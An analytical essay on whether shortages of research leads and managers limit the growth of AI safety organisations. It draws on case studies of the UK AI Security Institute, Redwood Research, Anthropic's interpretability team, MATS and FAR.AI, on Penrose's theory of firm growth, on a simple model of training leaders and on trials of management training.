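Whether organisations have grown, stalled or shrunk is better evidence of a manager shortage than hiring decisions are, because no one can observe how a rejected manager would have performed. If senior supervision is the tightest limit, an organisation should grow soon after it finds people who can lead teams, and should run into trouble if it hires juniors without them. If money is the limit, staff numbers should follow the grants, and the quality of the work should stay about the same.

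Few safety organisations have published enough to test whether a shortage of research managers limits new institutions, and nearly all of those that have are organisations that survived. A group that gave up after a year of looking for a director leaves no annual review. Official accounts name the people who joined but seldom mention those who declined. There is also no comparison group, such as a second institute that received the same funding without the same scientists, so the argument rests mostly on the order of events.

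### The UK AI Security Institute

In 2023, the British government set up the AI Security Institute (called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) to test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and study how to make them safer. According to the institute, its parent department had one AI researcher in June 2023, an adviser to the minister. In the *third progress report*, the institute's chair, technology investor Ian Hogarth (2024), counted 23 technical researchers in February 2024 and aimed for 50 to 60 by the end of the year. The institute had more than 30 by May 2024. Its technical team had reached 100 by August 2025, according to its job advert *Research Director* (2025).

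Its scientific leaders came from AI companies and universities. Geoffrey Irving had led safety teams at OpenAI and then Google DeepMind. Jade Leung, who became chief technology officer, had led OpenAI's governance team. Chris Summerfield was a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, and Yarin Gal was also an academic. Some early appointees soon left. David Krueger, who had helped to set up the institute, returned to university work after six months, and Rumman Chowdhury gave up a research director's post within about four months of the announcement.

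Money and political backing came first, and the institute already had the 23 researchers when Irving and Summerfield joined. Their arrival gave it three research directors, including Gal, or one for about every eight researchers. The institute roughly quadrupled in size over the next 18 months.

This order fits the supervision view fairly well, but Hogarth also used the senior scientists' names to recruit, inviting researchers who would love to work with them to apply. In July 2023 a potential recruit had doubted that the institute would ever get someone like Irving. A well-known lead can therefore raise headcount both by making it possible to supervise more juniors and by attracting good ones. An unknown lead with as much time to supervise might fill fewer posts.

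Hogarth measured progress mainly by the team's combined experience working on the most advanced AI, which rose from 150 to 168 years between November 2023 and January 2024. If all of that experience belonged to the 23 researchers, they averaged about seven years each. Such people need much less supervision than recent graduates, so a new institute that hires mostly juniors would probably grow more slowly with the same number of leads. But Hogarth's institute has also given young people teams to run. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that Xander Davies, 25, leads the institute's red team, which attacks AI models to find their weaknesses.

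The AI Security Institute could afford more staff at its present salaries. Its *About* page lists funding of £66 million a year. If all 100 technical staff earned the top salary of £145,000, they would cost about £17 million a year including pensions, roughly a quarter of the budget. The rest has to cover policy and operations staff, computing, grants and outside partners.

The institute cannot match what AI companies pay. The Star reports that nobody below the senior leaders can earn more than £145,000, that recruiting is a challenge, and that many staff gave up packages worth millions. Company shares widen the gap. Hogarth was an early backer of Anthropic and sold his stake after joining the institute to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and about $1.5 trillion when it listed.

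The institute generally pays senior technical staff £105,000 to £145,000, but said in 2025 that it would consider paying a research director more. It wanted someone who had led research teams and, typically, had at least five years of experience in machine learning research. Higher pay for research leads would be consistent with their being scarcer than other researchers, but senior people earn more almost everywhere.

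A charity with the same budget might find recruitment harder, because the institute can offer researchers access to leading models before their release, priority use of public computing worth more than £1.5 billion, and direct contact with the prime minister's office. Some of its staff call the job a "tour of duty", which suggests they accept the pay partly because they do not expect to stay permanently.

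The AI Security Institute's growth may have slowed since 2025. In October 2026 it still gave its size as "over 100 technical staff", though it said it was scaling quickly. "Over 100" could mean 105 or 150. The Star's figure of roughly 100 employees in May 2026 does little to narrow that range, because it is hard to reconcile with more than 100 technical staff plus policy and operations staff.

The AI Security Institute listed eight openings that October. Four only invited expressions of interest, including one for research directors, 14 months after the institute first advertised for one. The other four were definite vacancies, and two of those were for people to lead engineering or a research workstream. Four is a small number for an organisation that wants to grow quickly, and half is a high proportion for leads. But one listing can cover several hires, and the institute may have filled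 the 2025 director's post and be looking for another director.

The AI Security Institute has also separated some of the research lead's duties into a different job. Its *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, advertised in August 2026, would turn broad questions into plans, set milestones and remove obstacles. Applicants need not be machine learning researchers, but they should have their own sense of which experiments are promising and be confident enough to recommend stopping work that isn't going well. The role is close to that of a research manager. The job requires security clearance, which narrows the pool of candidates because applicants should normally have lived in Britain for the past five years.

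Whether output per person fell depends on how output is measured. Ilott and Leung's *Our First Year* reported evaluations of 16 models by November 2024, and Beaumont's *Our 2025 year in review* (2025) reported a total of more than 30 by December 2025. The institute therefore tested about as many models in its second year as in its first, with perhaps three times the technical staff.

But by 2025 the work had changed. The institute was testing how AI agents behave over many steps, which takes longer than asking a model hundreds of questions. It had also published a study of political persuasion with more than 76,000 participants and built software that other governments use for their own tests. In April 2026 it released findings on Anthropic's Mythos model six days after the company announced it, and security experts cited them widely. The institute's quality does not seem to have collapsed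 as it grew, but these examples don't show that the hundredth researcher added as much as the thirtieth.

Beaumont's review lists stronger leadership as one of the year's ten achievements. It does not mention a failed search or anything that had held the institute back. A government body has little reason to publish such things, so the omission is weak evidence that everything went smoothly.

The next few years will be a better test. In October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised the institute an extra £120 million. Spread over three years, that would raise its budget by about 60%. Its leadership is changing at the same time. Oliver Ilott was director in late 2024 and Adam Beaumont a year later. By the end of November 2026 the directors were Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who wrote the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security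 Institute* (2026). Leung stepped back from full-time work in September for personal reasons and became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Irving now leads Resolution.

If the technical team grows by half despite these changes, money and a strong reputation can probably make up for the loss of some senior people. If it stays near 100, a shortage of leads is one possible reason, along with the pay scale and clearance rules.

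### Redwood Research

Redwood Research, a Berkeley non-profit, ran into trouble despite having money and staff. In October 2021 it had ten people, led by Nate Thomas, Buck Shlegeris and Bill Zito, and planned to grow into a much larger alignment lab. It expanded, then cut back. Thomas, its chief executive, later called the attempt to grow too quickly its most important error so far. He believed that it had led to other mistakes, put stress on the leaders' "relative inexperience in management" and given some employees an unexpectedly bad time.

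Thomas expected the smaller organisation to give each person better management and its researchers more chances to develop. The supervision view predicts this trade-off. Thomas's account is also unusually good evidence, because the leader of an organisation has little to gain from admitting that its management was the problem.

Outside critics made similar points, writing that Redwood had hired almost entirely from the effective altruism community and had few senior researchers. Its most experienced machine learning researcher had spent four years at OpenAI, which the critics compared to the experience of a new PhD graduate. A commenter who had advised Redwood thought some of the problems were normal for a new organisation and others were avoidable. The commenter suggested fairly basic steps, such as management coaching for Shlegeris and specific praise for each employee at least once a week.

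Coaching alone might not have been enough. Thomas thought Redwood grew too fast partly because it lacked a very clear idea of the kind of research it wanted to produce. Deciding this is a research lead's job. A good research manager could have made the staff happier and kept their projects on schedule, but could not have told them which projects were worth doing. Redwood's leaders were also running the Constellation office, which took time they could have spent on either problem.

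Redwood later became known for AI control, which looks for ways to use AI models safely even if the models are trying to cause harm. This gave it a clear agenda some time before its two-year grant from Coefficient Giving. At about $35 million a year, the grant would pay for 175 researchers at $200,000 each, though Redwood need not hire nearly that many, since it can also spend the money on computing and higher salaries. Redwood now has a second chance to grow quickly, with an agenda it lacked the first time and leaders who have already made the mistake once, so inexperience would be a less convincing explanation if it ran into the same difficulties again.

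### Anthropic's interpretability team

Anthropic's interpretability team said that management capacity would probably limit its growth, even though it had a clear agenda and a rich employer. In April 2024, *Circuits Updates* (Olah, Carter and colleagues, 2024) reported that the team had 17 people, had hired ten during 2023 and expected to keep growing substantially into 2025. The manager's post had been hard to fill because the team wanted someone who had worked in research or engineering, enjoyed managing both people and projects, and was enthusiastic about its agenda.

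The field was so small that an experienced research manager could hardly have come from inside it. Olah and colleagues estimated that there were perhaps 50 full-time jobs in the Anthropic team's branch of interpretability. Anthropic employed about a third of the people in those jobs. If all 50 people had worked in teams of five, there would have been only ten leads, most of them presumably busy. Any new research area will have this problem for its first few years, however much money it attracts.

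Anthropic seems to have realised this. Its advert from the same month, *Team Manager, Interpretability*, was for someone with at least two years' management experience and either experience with the team's research or the motivation to learn more about it. Many engineering managers would have met both conditions.

In a discussion of the team's needs, someone who worked on MATS's 2024 report guessed that each manager allows the team to take on five to ten more iterators. If the manager is responsible for about half of what the team then produces, and the organisation could not otherwise have hired those people, the manager is worth 2.5 to 5 employees (0.5 × 5 to 0.5 × 10). That is much more than Filan's figures imply for a research manager at MATS, who adds the output of a single fellow. The jobs differ, though, because an Anthropic manager makes it possible to employ people, whereas MATS's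 research managers help fellows who would mostly be there anyway.

The same person predicted that if the shortage got bad enough, Anthropic would make the job less demanding, as Google DeepMind had done by separating people managers from research leads. By November 2024 Anthropic was advertising for a manager to handle people, projects and performance, while a technical research lead was mainly responsible for research direction. The prediction looks right, although Anthropic may have divided the work this way from the start.

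In November 2025 Anthropic was again advertising for a research manager in interpretability. It now wanted a minimum of two to five years' experience and a background in machine learning or a related technical field, so it does not seem to have lowered its requirements. Three adverts in 19 months could mean that the job stayed empty, or equally that Anthropic filled it each time, grew, and needed another manager. The team's size in each of those months would show which.

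The team did important work despite a shortage of managers. Around the time it complained about the shortage, it finished *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a widely read paper on finding meaningful concepts inside a large commercial model. An Anthropic employee said the paper would have been impossible without research engineers who could solve very hard engineering problems, and thought MATS had underrated such engineers. So the team may have needed more engineers to produce results, as well as more managers to grow.

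### MATS and its senior research managers

In March 2026 MATS advertised for senior research managers, with the stated aim of scaling its research management capacity. People in this role manage and coach research managers, watch for struggling fellows and projects, and test changes that the rest of the programme might adopt.

With three or four research managers sharing 20 to 64 fellows, each might have as few as five or as many as 21. MATS made 126 offers for summer 2026. At six fellows per manager, it would need 21 managers and six or seven senior managers above them, but at 16 per manager it would need only eight managers and two or three senior ones. MATS says the number depends on what the mentors and fellows need. That is sensible, but it means outsiders can't tell when MATS has run out of capacity.

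Adding a layer of management immediately reduces the time experienced managers have for fellows. If promotion halves the number of fellows a manager supports, as it did for the London manager, someone else has to take on the rest before the programme benefits. An organisation that promotes several of its best managers at once may therefore perform worse for a few months before it improves.

MATS does not seem to pay much extra for the senior job. The Berkeley salary range, $160,000 to $200,000, is $20,000 to $30,000 above a research manager's, and in London the two ranges have the same maximum. Experienced managers of technical teams and product or project managers from technology companies can apply without having done research management. Either MATS expects to find enough good people at these salaries, or it is counting on candidates' desire to work in AI safety.

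It has also been hiring for operations. One recent post was to build databases and other internal systems, and another was to run admissions for three or more rounds a year, each with over 100 fellows and 50 mentors. A programme that takes in a hundred people at a time needs more than research managers to grow, which supports Kairos's argument about generalists.

Kidd says that fellows' results improved as MATS grew, but those gains could have come from stronger applicants. MATS could separate the effect of supervision from that of applicant strength by randomly assigning six fellows to some managers and 12 to others. Senior research managers already collect feedback from fellows and mentors for their own sub-teams and track which fellows meet their milestones, so MATS could see within a year how much support fellows lose when a manager has twice as many. This would be the field's first direct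 measurement of a supervision ratio.

### FAR.AI, Apollo Research and METR

FAR.AI, a research non-profit founded in 2022, received more than $30 million in funding commitments during 2025 from Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Schmidt Sciences and others. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), published in January, sets out a plan to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year. FAR.AI also intended to start a technical governance team, take on at least 20 fellows a year and run three large workshops annually instead of two.

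At $200,000 each, 30 researchers would cost $6 million a year, so FAR.AI's funding commitments could pay for them for five years if it spent nothing on anything else. It will also have other expenses, including fellowships and events, but the cost of salaries is unlikely to stop it from doubling.

A shortage of supervisors could limit FAR.AI's growth. Fifteen more researchers in teams of five need three more leads, and the governance team needs another. If each fellow stays for three months, 20 fellows a year means about five at any time, all of whom need mentors. FAR.AI's announcement does not explain where the leads and mentors would come from. The plan is reasonable if FAR.AI already has researchers who are ready to lead, which it may. Redwood's experience is a reason to ask whether it does before the new staff arrive.

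The announcement is a target and a thank-you to donors, so it can't show that the plan worked. FAR.AI also aims for three to five major technical breakthroughs by 2028, but that goal is too vague to measure output per person. A fairer test would be whether its researchers each publish as much useful work, and stay as long, once it has 30 of them.

Apollo Research and METR, which test AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, began as small teams led by people who could already direct research. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, had worked at OpenAI, and METR grew out of another safety organisation, the Alignment Research Center. Apollo hired a chief operating officer early, which fits the idea that small groups gain most from having someone to run operations, though an organisation that was going to succeed anyway might also find it easier to attract such a person.

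### Growth in one place and loss in another

| Organisation | People | Money | Where leaders came from | Limit named by the organisation or its leaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | 23 technical staff (February 2024), over 30 (May 2024), 100 (August 2025), over 100 (October 2026) | £66 million a year, with an extra £120 million announced in October 2026 | Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Oxford, British intelligence | None |
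| Redwood Research | 10 staff (October 2021), then expansion and contraction | More than $70 million over two years, granted in 2026 | Mostly the effective altruism community | Inexperienced management and an unclear research aim |
| Anthropic's interpretability team | 17 (April 2024) | Not given | Not given | Management capacity |
| MATS | 126 offers to fellows (summer 2026) | Not given | Its own staff and technology companies | Research management capacity |
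| FAR.AI | 15 researchers (January 2026), over 30 planned | More than $30 million committed in 2025 | Not given | None |

The two organisations that have said the most about management, Redwood and Anthropic's interpretability team, both had money at the time. Redwood hired without enough experienced managers and regretted it, while Anthropic waited for a good one. The UK institute took on well-known scientists as it grew and seems to have avoided Redwood's problems. These cases are some evidence for the supervision view, at least for organisations that already have money. They can't be used to estimate how many good groups never got a first grant, because the table doesn't include such groups.

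Irving's career shows that some of this growth is movement within the field. His moves from Google DeepMind to the UK institute and then to Resolution each helped the new employer, but whether AI safety as a whole gained depends on what happened to the people he left behind. If DeepMind promoted someone who was ready to lead, the field gained a research lead. If the old team broke up, the new institution's growth came from shrinking the old one.

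The same applies to Leung, who left OpenAI for the institute, and to its many other recruits from AI companies. Some may have been doing work unrelated to safety, in which case their move was a clear gain. The institute's pages give its leaders' previous employers but no information about what happened to the teams they left.

A single organisation can grow much faster than the field because it can hire research leaders from other organisations. When the UK institute was hiring its first scientists, it could recruit from several larger employers. In 2026 and 2027, the institute, Redwood, Resolution and FAR.AI will all have new money and want people who can lead research. They can't all fill those posts by hiring from one another. Even if each could have doubled in size had it been expanding alone, the four together may grow much less, or may bid up salaries until some of the new money goes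 to paying the same people more.

Hiring people from outside the field avoids this drawback. Summerfield, who came to lead research on how AI affects society, had spent his career in neuroscience, although he had worked with DeepMind since its early days. Beaumont had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Both had led people before, and neither left an AI safety team without a leader when he joined. The institute could use them because some of its work, such as measuring persuasion or dealing with the security services, draws on skills that other fields already teach. A new institute could open without taking its leads from Redwood or DeepMind if it planned its first research programmes around such experienced people.

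## How quickly research leaders can be trained

Organisations that cannot hire enough research leads from each other or from other fields have to train their own, which takes up their existing leads' time. The economist Edith Penrose put this problem at the centre of *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (1959), where she argued that even a firm with money and good opportunities can expand only as fast as its existing managers can bring in new ones.

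Edith Penrose argued that managers are useful to a firm largely because they have experience working together. A newcomer may be very able but does not yet know how colleagues reach decisions or which solutions they have already tried. Existing managers have to explain much of this in person, because no manual contains all of it, and give the newcomer real work to learn from. This leaves them less time to plan and run the expansion. A firm that grows too fast ends up with many new managers and few experienced people free to train them, so its growth slows. Economists call this the Penrose effect.

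The effect limits how fast a firm can grow, but not how large it can become. Tan and Mahoney (2007) explain in *The Dynamics of Japanese Firm Growth in U.S. Industries* that newcomers eventually gain enough experience to train others. Managers who have dealt with the same problem several times can also turn their solution into a routine that needs little of their attention. Both give the firm spare managerial capacity for its next expansion.

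In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, the reviewer similarly suspects that Longview and Coefficient Giving's technical team could not have added grantmakers much faster without losing quality, though neither funder has said so.

### Whether fast-growing firms slow down

Penrose's theory predicts that a firm that grows quickly in one period will grow more slowly in the next. Lockett, Wiklund and Davidsson (2007), in *Re-examining And Extending Penrose's Growth Theory*, tested this on 6,433 Swedish firms that had grown between 1987 and 1996. They separated growth through hiring from growth through buying other firms, and found that past hiring held back later hiring. A fuller 2011 version of the study reached the same conclusion with 11,525 firms.

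*Acquisitive and Organic Growth in Penrose's Theory* (Lucini-Paioni, Desyllas and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on 144,705 Dutch firms between 2011 and 2019 and found a much stronger effect. When a firm's growth was ten percentage points higher in one year, its growth the next year was about 4.4 points lower, after allowing for size, age and several other differences. The Swedish figure was about one point. The average Dutch firm had roughly 13 employees, compared with 42 in Sweden, which makes the Dutch study more relevant to small safety organisations. The slowdown was also greater among the smaller half of Dutch firms (five points) than among the larger half (three points).

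A shortage of managers is only one possible reason for the slowdown. A firm that has just grown quickly may have used up its easiest opportunities, which would slow its growth even if it had managers to spare. Lockett and colleagues thought a lack of new opportunities might be the greater obstacle in a modern economy. They also cited the economist Paul Geroski, who doubted that the costs of absorbing new managers were high, because he saw little sign of them in the growth rates of real firms.

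The statistical method may also exaggerate the effect. It compares each year with the same firm's average over the whole period, and one unusually fast year raises that average, so the firm's other years look slow by comparison even if its growth is random. For every ten points of extra growth in the fast year, random growth would produce an apparent slowdown of roughly one point with about nine yearly observations per firm, as in Sweden, and two or three points with about four, as in the Netherlands. These figures are rough because the researchers also allowed for firm size and other factors, but they suggest that the Swedish result is weak evidence and that the true Dutch effect may be well below 4.4 points.

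Tan and Mahoney's own study is smaller but more informative about why firms slow down. They followed 118 investments that Japanese manufacturers made in American industries between 1978 and 1990, and compared staff growth in the first three years with growth in the next three. On average, fast early growth did not lead to a slowdown. A slowdown followed mainly where the parent company had sent few experienced staff from Japan at the start. Where it had sent more, fast growth tended to continue, presumably because those staff had time to train local managers.

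Growth was also less likely to last in industries with unpredictable sales. Tan and Mahoney think managers there found it hard to learn from experience because they could not tell which of their decisions had worked. Research leads face the same difficulty, so new ones will probably learn slowly.

The Japanese evidence has weaknesses. Missing data reduced the sample from 324 investments to 118, and companies may have sent their best people to the ventures they expected to do well. The result for experienced staff also weakened when Tan and Mahoney tested it alongside the other factors, and they describe earlier studies of the Penrose effect as supportive but not robust. Still, Tan and Mahoney's findings fit Redwood's first expansion.

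Buying another firm partly avoids the problem, because its managers already know how to work together. The Swedish researchers found that acquisitions helped a firm grow straight away. In the Netherlands, acquisitions slightly reduced hiring in the following year, while managers were busy combining the two firms, but raised it two to four years later. An institute that takes over an existing research team should probably expect a similar delay before it can grow quickly.

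### How fast leaders can multiply

A simple model shows how much the speed of training matters. Suppose each leader supervises *s* juniors, training takes *T* years, and a share *q* of the juniors then become leaders. Each year, a share *d* of existing leaders leave. The number of leaders grows at a yearly rate of

*g* = *qs*/*T* − *d*

The term *qs*/*T* is the number of new leaders that each existing leader trains per year. If each leader has five juniors, training takes four years and one junior in five becomes a leader, the term equals 5 × 0.2 ÷ 4 = 0.25, or one new leader per existing leader every four years. If 5% of leaders leave each year, the growth rate is 0.20 per year, and the number of leaders doubles in about 3.5 years. If two juniors in five become leaders, the growth rate rises to 0.45, and the number doubles in about 1.5 years.

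Halving the training time would have the same effect as doubling the share of juniors who become leaders. Giving each leader more juniors helps only if the juniors still learn as much. If each leader takes on ten juniors instead of five, and the share who become leaders falls from 20% to 10%, the field gains junior staff but trains no more leaders than before.

The formula assumes that there is money for every post, enough good juniors apply, every leader is willing to train them, and new leaders are as good as old ones. It also assumes that the same proportion of juniors finishes training each year. In a growing field, most juniors have started recently, so a smaller proportion is close to finishing. If everyone trains for exactly four years, the growth rate falls from 0.20 to about 0.14 in the slower case and from 0.45 to about 0.24 in the faster one. Doubling then takes about five years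 in the slower case and just under three in the faster one.

Recruiting from outside speeds growth most while the field is small. A field with 100 leaders and a growth rate of 0.20 doubles in about 3.5 years. If it also recruits ten leaders a year from universities or industry, it doubles in about 2.6 years. The next doubling takes about 2.9 years, because ten recruits are a smaller share of a field of 200.

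Outsiders also need training, as Penrose would point out, but if each of the ten recruits takes up as much of a leader's time as two juniors for a year, together they displace only 20 of the field's 500 juniors. That lowers the growth from internal training by about 0.01, while the recruits themselves add 0.10 in the first year. Outside recruitment would be worthwhile even if half the recruits proved unsuitable, provided they did no serious damage before leaving.

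### Comparing the model with the field

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the number of full-time staff in technical AI safety has been growing by 21% a year, and the number of technical organisations by 24%. A rate of 0.20 in the simple formula equals 22% a year, because growth compounds continuously. The close match is partly luck, since the inputs are illustrative and the formula counts leaders rather than all staff. If every junior trained for exactly four years, nearly three in ten would have to become leaders to keep up with 21% growth.

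The number of technical organisations has been growing slightly faster than their staff, so the average organisation has been getting smaller. This means more people are needed to run organisations, even if each research lead supervises as many juniors as before. The trend would also be consistent with Kidd's view that founders are important to growth, though it does not show that founders are scarce.

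In non-technical work, such as policy and advocacy, growth has instead been roughly linear since 2010, despite some acceleration around 2023, according to *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, which counts 45 organisations with 489 full-time staff. The model would give linear growth if a steady number of leaders arrived from outside each year and internal training only replaced those who left. This explanation is plausible because policy groups can hire people who learned the work in government or politics, but changes in funding could produce the same pattern.

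The growth Kidd wants would require much more training. Under the simple formula, with other inputs unchanged, about 27% of juniors would have to become leaders for tenfold growth in eight years, and 50% for hundredfold growth. Few organisations could expect half their junior researchers to be able and willing to lead a team after four years, so hundredfold growth would depend on outsiders, shorter training or less supervision for each junior.

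A contributor to MATS's 2024 report suggested that building each new safety team would take roughly one or two amplifiers trained as managers and five to ten trained iterators. This roughly matches the model's ratio of five juniors per leader. But an amplifier who can manage people may not be able to choose a research agenda, so a team built this way may lack scientific leadership unless an existing lead provides it.

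The same person noted that many organisations promote managers from within, especially if they have many junior staff who have been there for more than a year and get on well with people. If someone can learn to manage in one year rather than four, only one junior in 20 has to become a manager to produce the same 0.25 new managers per existing manager each year (5 × 0.05 ÷ 1). This is another reason to expect a shortage of research managers to be easier to fix than a shortage of research leads.

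### Learning to manage at MATS

The research manager posts at MATS are the field's closest thing to a management apprenticeship. A new manager follows several fellows' projects from start to finish and can later move up to manage other research managers. MATS's recruitment post gives a few examples of how people came to the job. Daniel Filan did a PhD in AI at Berkeley, decided against a research career and became a senior research manager. He also helped select mentors and co-authored a paper with a fellow. Avery Griffin joined AI Safety Camp in late 2021, left a job to do research on a grant, and became a MATS fellow before managing others.

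Both had research experience before they became research managers, so MATS did not have to teach them everything. Jeffrey Heninger had worked in fusion physics and taught undergraduates, and he describes the job as halfway between researcher and teacher. Griffin thinks good research managers learn to identify, in a 30-minute conversation, needs that a fellow has not mentioned. This skill should improve with practice, and managers get plenty because new fellows arrive several times a year.

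Ryan Kidd learned to lead in a similar way. On the Into AI Safety podcast, Kidd recalls being one of five participants in MATS's pilot and giving the organisers many suggestions. They then invited Kidd to help run the next programme. Kidd had a physics PhD and had led a university group and Scouts, but had never managed people professionally. Both original leaders soon left, and Kidd became co-director. This suggests that some people can learn to run a growing organisation quickly, though accounts like this one leave out people who tried the same thing and failed.

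Most of the evidence of results comes from satisfied participants. A former fellow said that having Heninger as a research manager more than doubled their productivity, far above the average estimate of 18%. Former staff wrote that they learned a lot about AI safety. None of these accounts shows whether MATS's research managers go on to lead research elsewhere, or whether they become better managers than people who learned the job in a technology company. MATS could answer the first question by reporting what its former research managers were doing two years after they left.

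*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that 80% of people who completed the MATS fellowship before 2025 went on to work in AI safety. A reviewer found a similar figure in a count covering several programmes, but warns against relying on it. The 80% figure is evidence that MATS alumni stay in the field, but not that MATS trained them to lead or that they would have gone elsewhere without it. A fairer comparison would be between fellows and applicants who were waitlisted but never admitted, since those applicants were nearly as strong.

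### Residencies and incubators

Kairos and Constellation set up the Generator Residency to train generalists, including people who might later run programmes or organisations. They planned for 15 to 30 residents to spend three months in Berkeley in summer 2026. Each resident would pitch a project, such as a conference or a recruitment service, then carry it out with a budget and a mentor. Some could continue for another three months. Residents received $6,000 a month, with housing and travel paid.

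The organisers hoped to place most of the residents who wanted jobs in full-time roles by August 2027, a year after the programme's end on 28 August 2026. Even a good placement rate would not by itself show that the programme had trained leaders. People in the field report a severe shortage of generalists, so able residents might have found jobs anyway, and a person can get a job without having learned to lead.

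The format still makes sense, because running a real project for three months gives people practice in planning, hiring help and dealing with problems, and gives employers something to judge. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* says its reviewer gained contacts, a mentor and time to learn from six months on a similar track of Constellation's Astra Fellowship. The reviewer could not imagine someone from outside the field becoming a field-builder without an opportunity like it. But these programmes train organisers, and most of the suggested projects would give a resident no practice in supervising research.

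Founder incubators help people start organisations rather than teaching them to manage research. Constellation's incubator offers office space, operational support and introductions to experts. Catalyze Impact supports new non-profits, and Kidd, who advises it, says both it and Seldon Lab have produced fantastic projects. *AI safety undervalues founders* credits Halcyon Futures with helping to launch seven organisations, including Goodfire, an interpretability company, and Transluce, which studies the behaviour of AI models.

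A list of new organisations is better evidence than a count of participants, but it does not show whether the organisations are good or would have started anyway. Oliver Habryka, when shown Kidd's list of Halcyon's seven organisations, was excited about two, quite negative about one, and neutral or unsure about the others. If informed people disagree this much about whether an organisation helps, the number of launches alone cannot show an incubator's value. It would be more useful to measure how many organisations survive three years, get independent ratings of their work, and compare accepted applicants with those who narrowly missed a place.

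Incubators may help mainly by giving founders credibility. Kidd says researchers have a clear route to funding, through good papers and a reference from a respected scientist, but would-be founders do not. Large funders often begin with three to six months of seed money, and founders need references even for that. Kidd thinks MATS would have struggled to grow without the contacts Kidd made at a workshop in the winter of 2021 to 2022. An incubator can provide such introductions within weeks, but founders still need years to gain research experience.

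People who already work at safety organisations and suddenly have to manage a team have fewer options. Successif and High Impact Professionals advise experienced people who want to enter the field, which helps organisations find managers but does little for a researcher who has just become one. Outside AI safety, companies and universities have run management courses for decades, and researchers have tested some of them much more rigorously than anyone has tested a safety programme.

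### Trials of management training

The best-known trial, reported in *Does Management Matter?* (Bloom et al., 2013), randomly divided 17 textile firms near Mumbai into two groups. Consultants spent a month assessing factories in both groups, then another four months in the first group's factories, helping managers adopt practices such as recording defects, maintaining machines on a schedule and tracking stock. Productivity in those factories rose by 17% in the first year, compared with the second group. Within three years, the first group had also opened more factories.

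That last result matters most for the growth of new institutions. The factories' owners trusted few people outside their families to run one, so firms with more male relatives tended to be larger. Bloom and colleagues thought that better records helped owners supervise managers from a distance, and so expand. Safety organisations that hire only people they already know may have a similar problem. A short weekly record of which projects are behind schedule might make research leads more willing to hand projects to managers they don't already know.

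When members of the same team returned about nine years later, the factories had dropped roughly half of the practices they had adopted, but they were still much better managed than the comparison group. The reasons firms gave most often for dropping practices included managers leaving and directors having too little time. A safety organisation with busy leaders and high staff turnover could lose what it had learned in the same way.

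The comparison has limits. A weaving factory makes the same product every day and its managers can count the defects, while a research team may work for a year before anyone knows whether its question was worth asking. The consultants also worked inside the factories for months, which is very different from sending a new team leader on a weekend course.

Mentoring in medical research is closer to the work of a research lead. In *Training Mentors of Clinical and Translational Research Scholars*, Pfund and colleagues (2014) studied 283 pairs of mentors and junior researchers at 16 academic medical centres, and randomly assigned about half of the mentors to an eight-hour course in skills such as communicating, setting clear expectations and helping juniors to become independent. Mentors who took the course reported greater improvement in their own skills than mentors who did not, and their juniors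 noticed more changes in their mentors' behaviour.

The juniors' reports make the trial by Pfund and colleagues stronger evidence than the feedback forms often used to evaluate leadership courses for heads of laboratories. People who have just spent two days on a course have good reason to believe it was useful. But the trial measured mentoring skills and behaviour rather than research results, so it cannot show whether the juniors did better research or became leaders sooner.

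The course took little time. If 50 research leads each spent eight hours on a similar one, that would total 400 hours, or about ten working weeks for one person. If it helped each lead supervise five juniors in 14 hours a week rather than 15, the 50 leads would save 50 hours a week and recover the time within two months. Nobody has shown that a mentoring course saves even that much, but a trial would be easy to run, and the course would be worthwhile even if it saved each lead only a quarter of an hour a week.

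### Whether anyone can teach research taste

Management training can plausibly teach people to plan projects, give useful feedback and delegate work. These tasks make up much of a research manager's job, but a research lead also needs research taste, which neither the factory trial nor the mentoring trial tested.

After its late 2025 interviews, MATS described research taste as perhaps the most essential skill for technical researchers and the hardest to develop. Kidd reports that most of the technical mentors whom Habryka rates highly care mainly about a fellow's ability to do research, and think taste and strategy can come later, on the job. Both views may be right, because people may acquire taste through years of practice under a good lead even if nobody knows how to teach it in a course. But this is the opinion of experienced researchers, who remember how they learned and cannot know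 whether another method would have been faster.

Research taste probably takes years to develop, partly because feedback is slow. A junior researcher who chooses one project a year and waits another year for the results will know how only about three choices turned out after four years. Someone who follows a whole team's projects sees many more outcomes. With six fellows in each of three cohorts a year, a MATS research manager could follow 36 projects in two years. However, mentors make most of the scientific decisions, and a project's importance may become clear only much later.

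MATS could test whether people learn research taste more quickly by following many projects. At the start of each cohort, research managers and fellows could write down which projects they expected to succeed and which they would stop. Two years later, experienced researchers who had not seen the predictions could rate the results. If managers' predictions improved with each cohort, this would be a useful way to train future leads. If they did not, the field would have more reason to think that leads must learn by making their own choices.

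Some programmes give people time and support to develop an original research agenda. Kidd mentions Refine and a residency run by the research organisations PIBBSS and Iliad. This work is much closer to a lead's job than a fellowship on a mentor's project is. But producing a new agenda doesn't prove that someone has good research taste, and the agenda's value may take even longer to judge than that of a single experiment.

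People planning to spend the money from Anthropic's listing could have new research managers much sooner than new team leads. An experienced project manager who joined a safety organisation in spring 2027, when more of the company's shares can be sold, could be supporting researchers within months. If training takes four years, a new graduate who started research at the same time would not be ready to lead a team until 2031. An institute that wants to open in 2027 or 2028 will have to find leads who already have several years of research experience. It could give each of them two or three juniors at first, along with a research manager and regular advice from an established lead.

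## Whether AI agents or other arrangements reduce the need for managers

A new institute that cannot find enough research leads might try to operate with fewer. AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little human help, can already do much of the coding and experimental work that junior researchers used to do. Donors can also fund research in ways that create few management posts, such as prizes or grants to teams that already have a leader.

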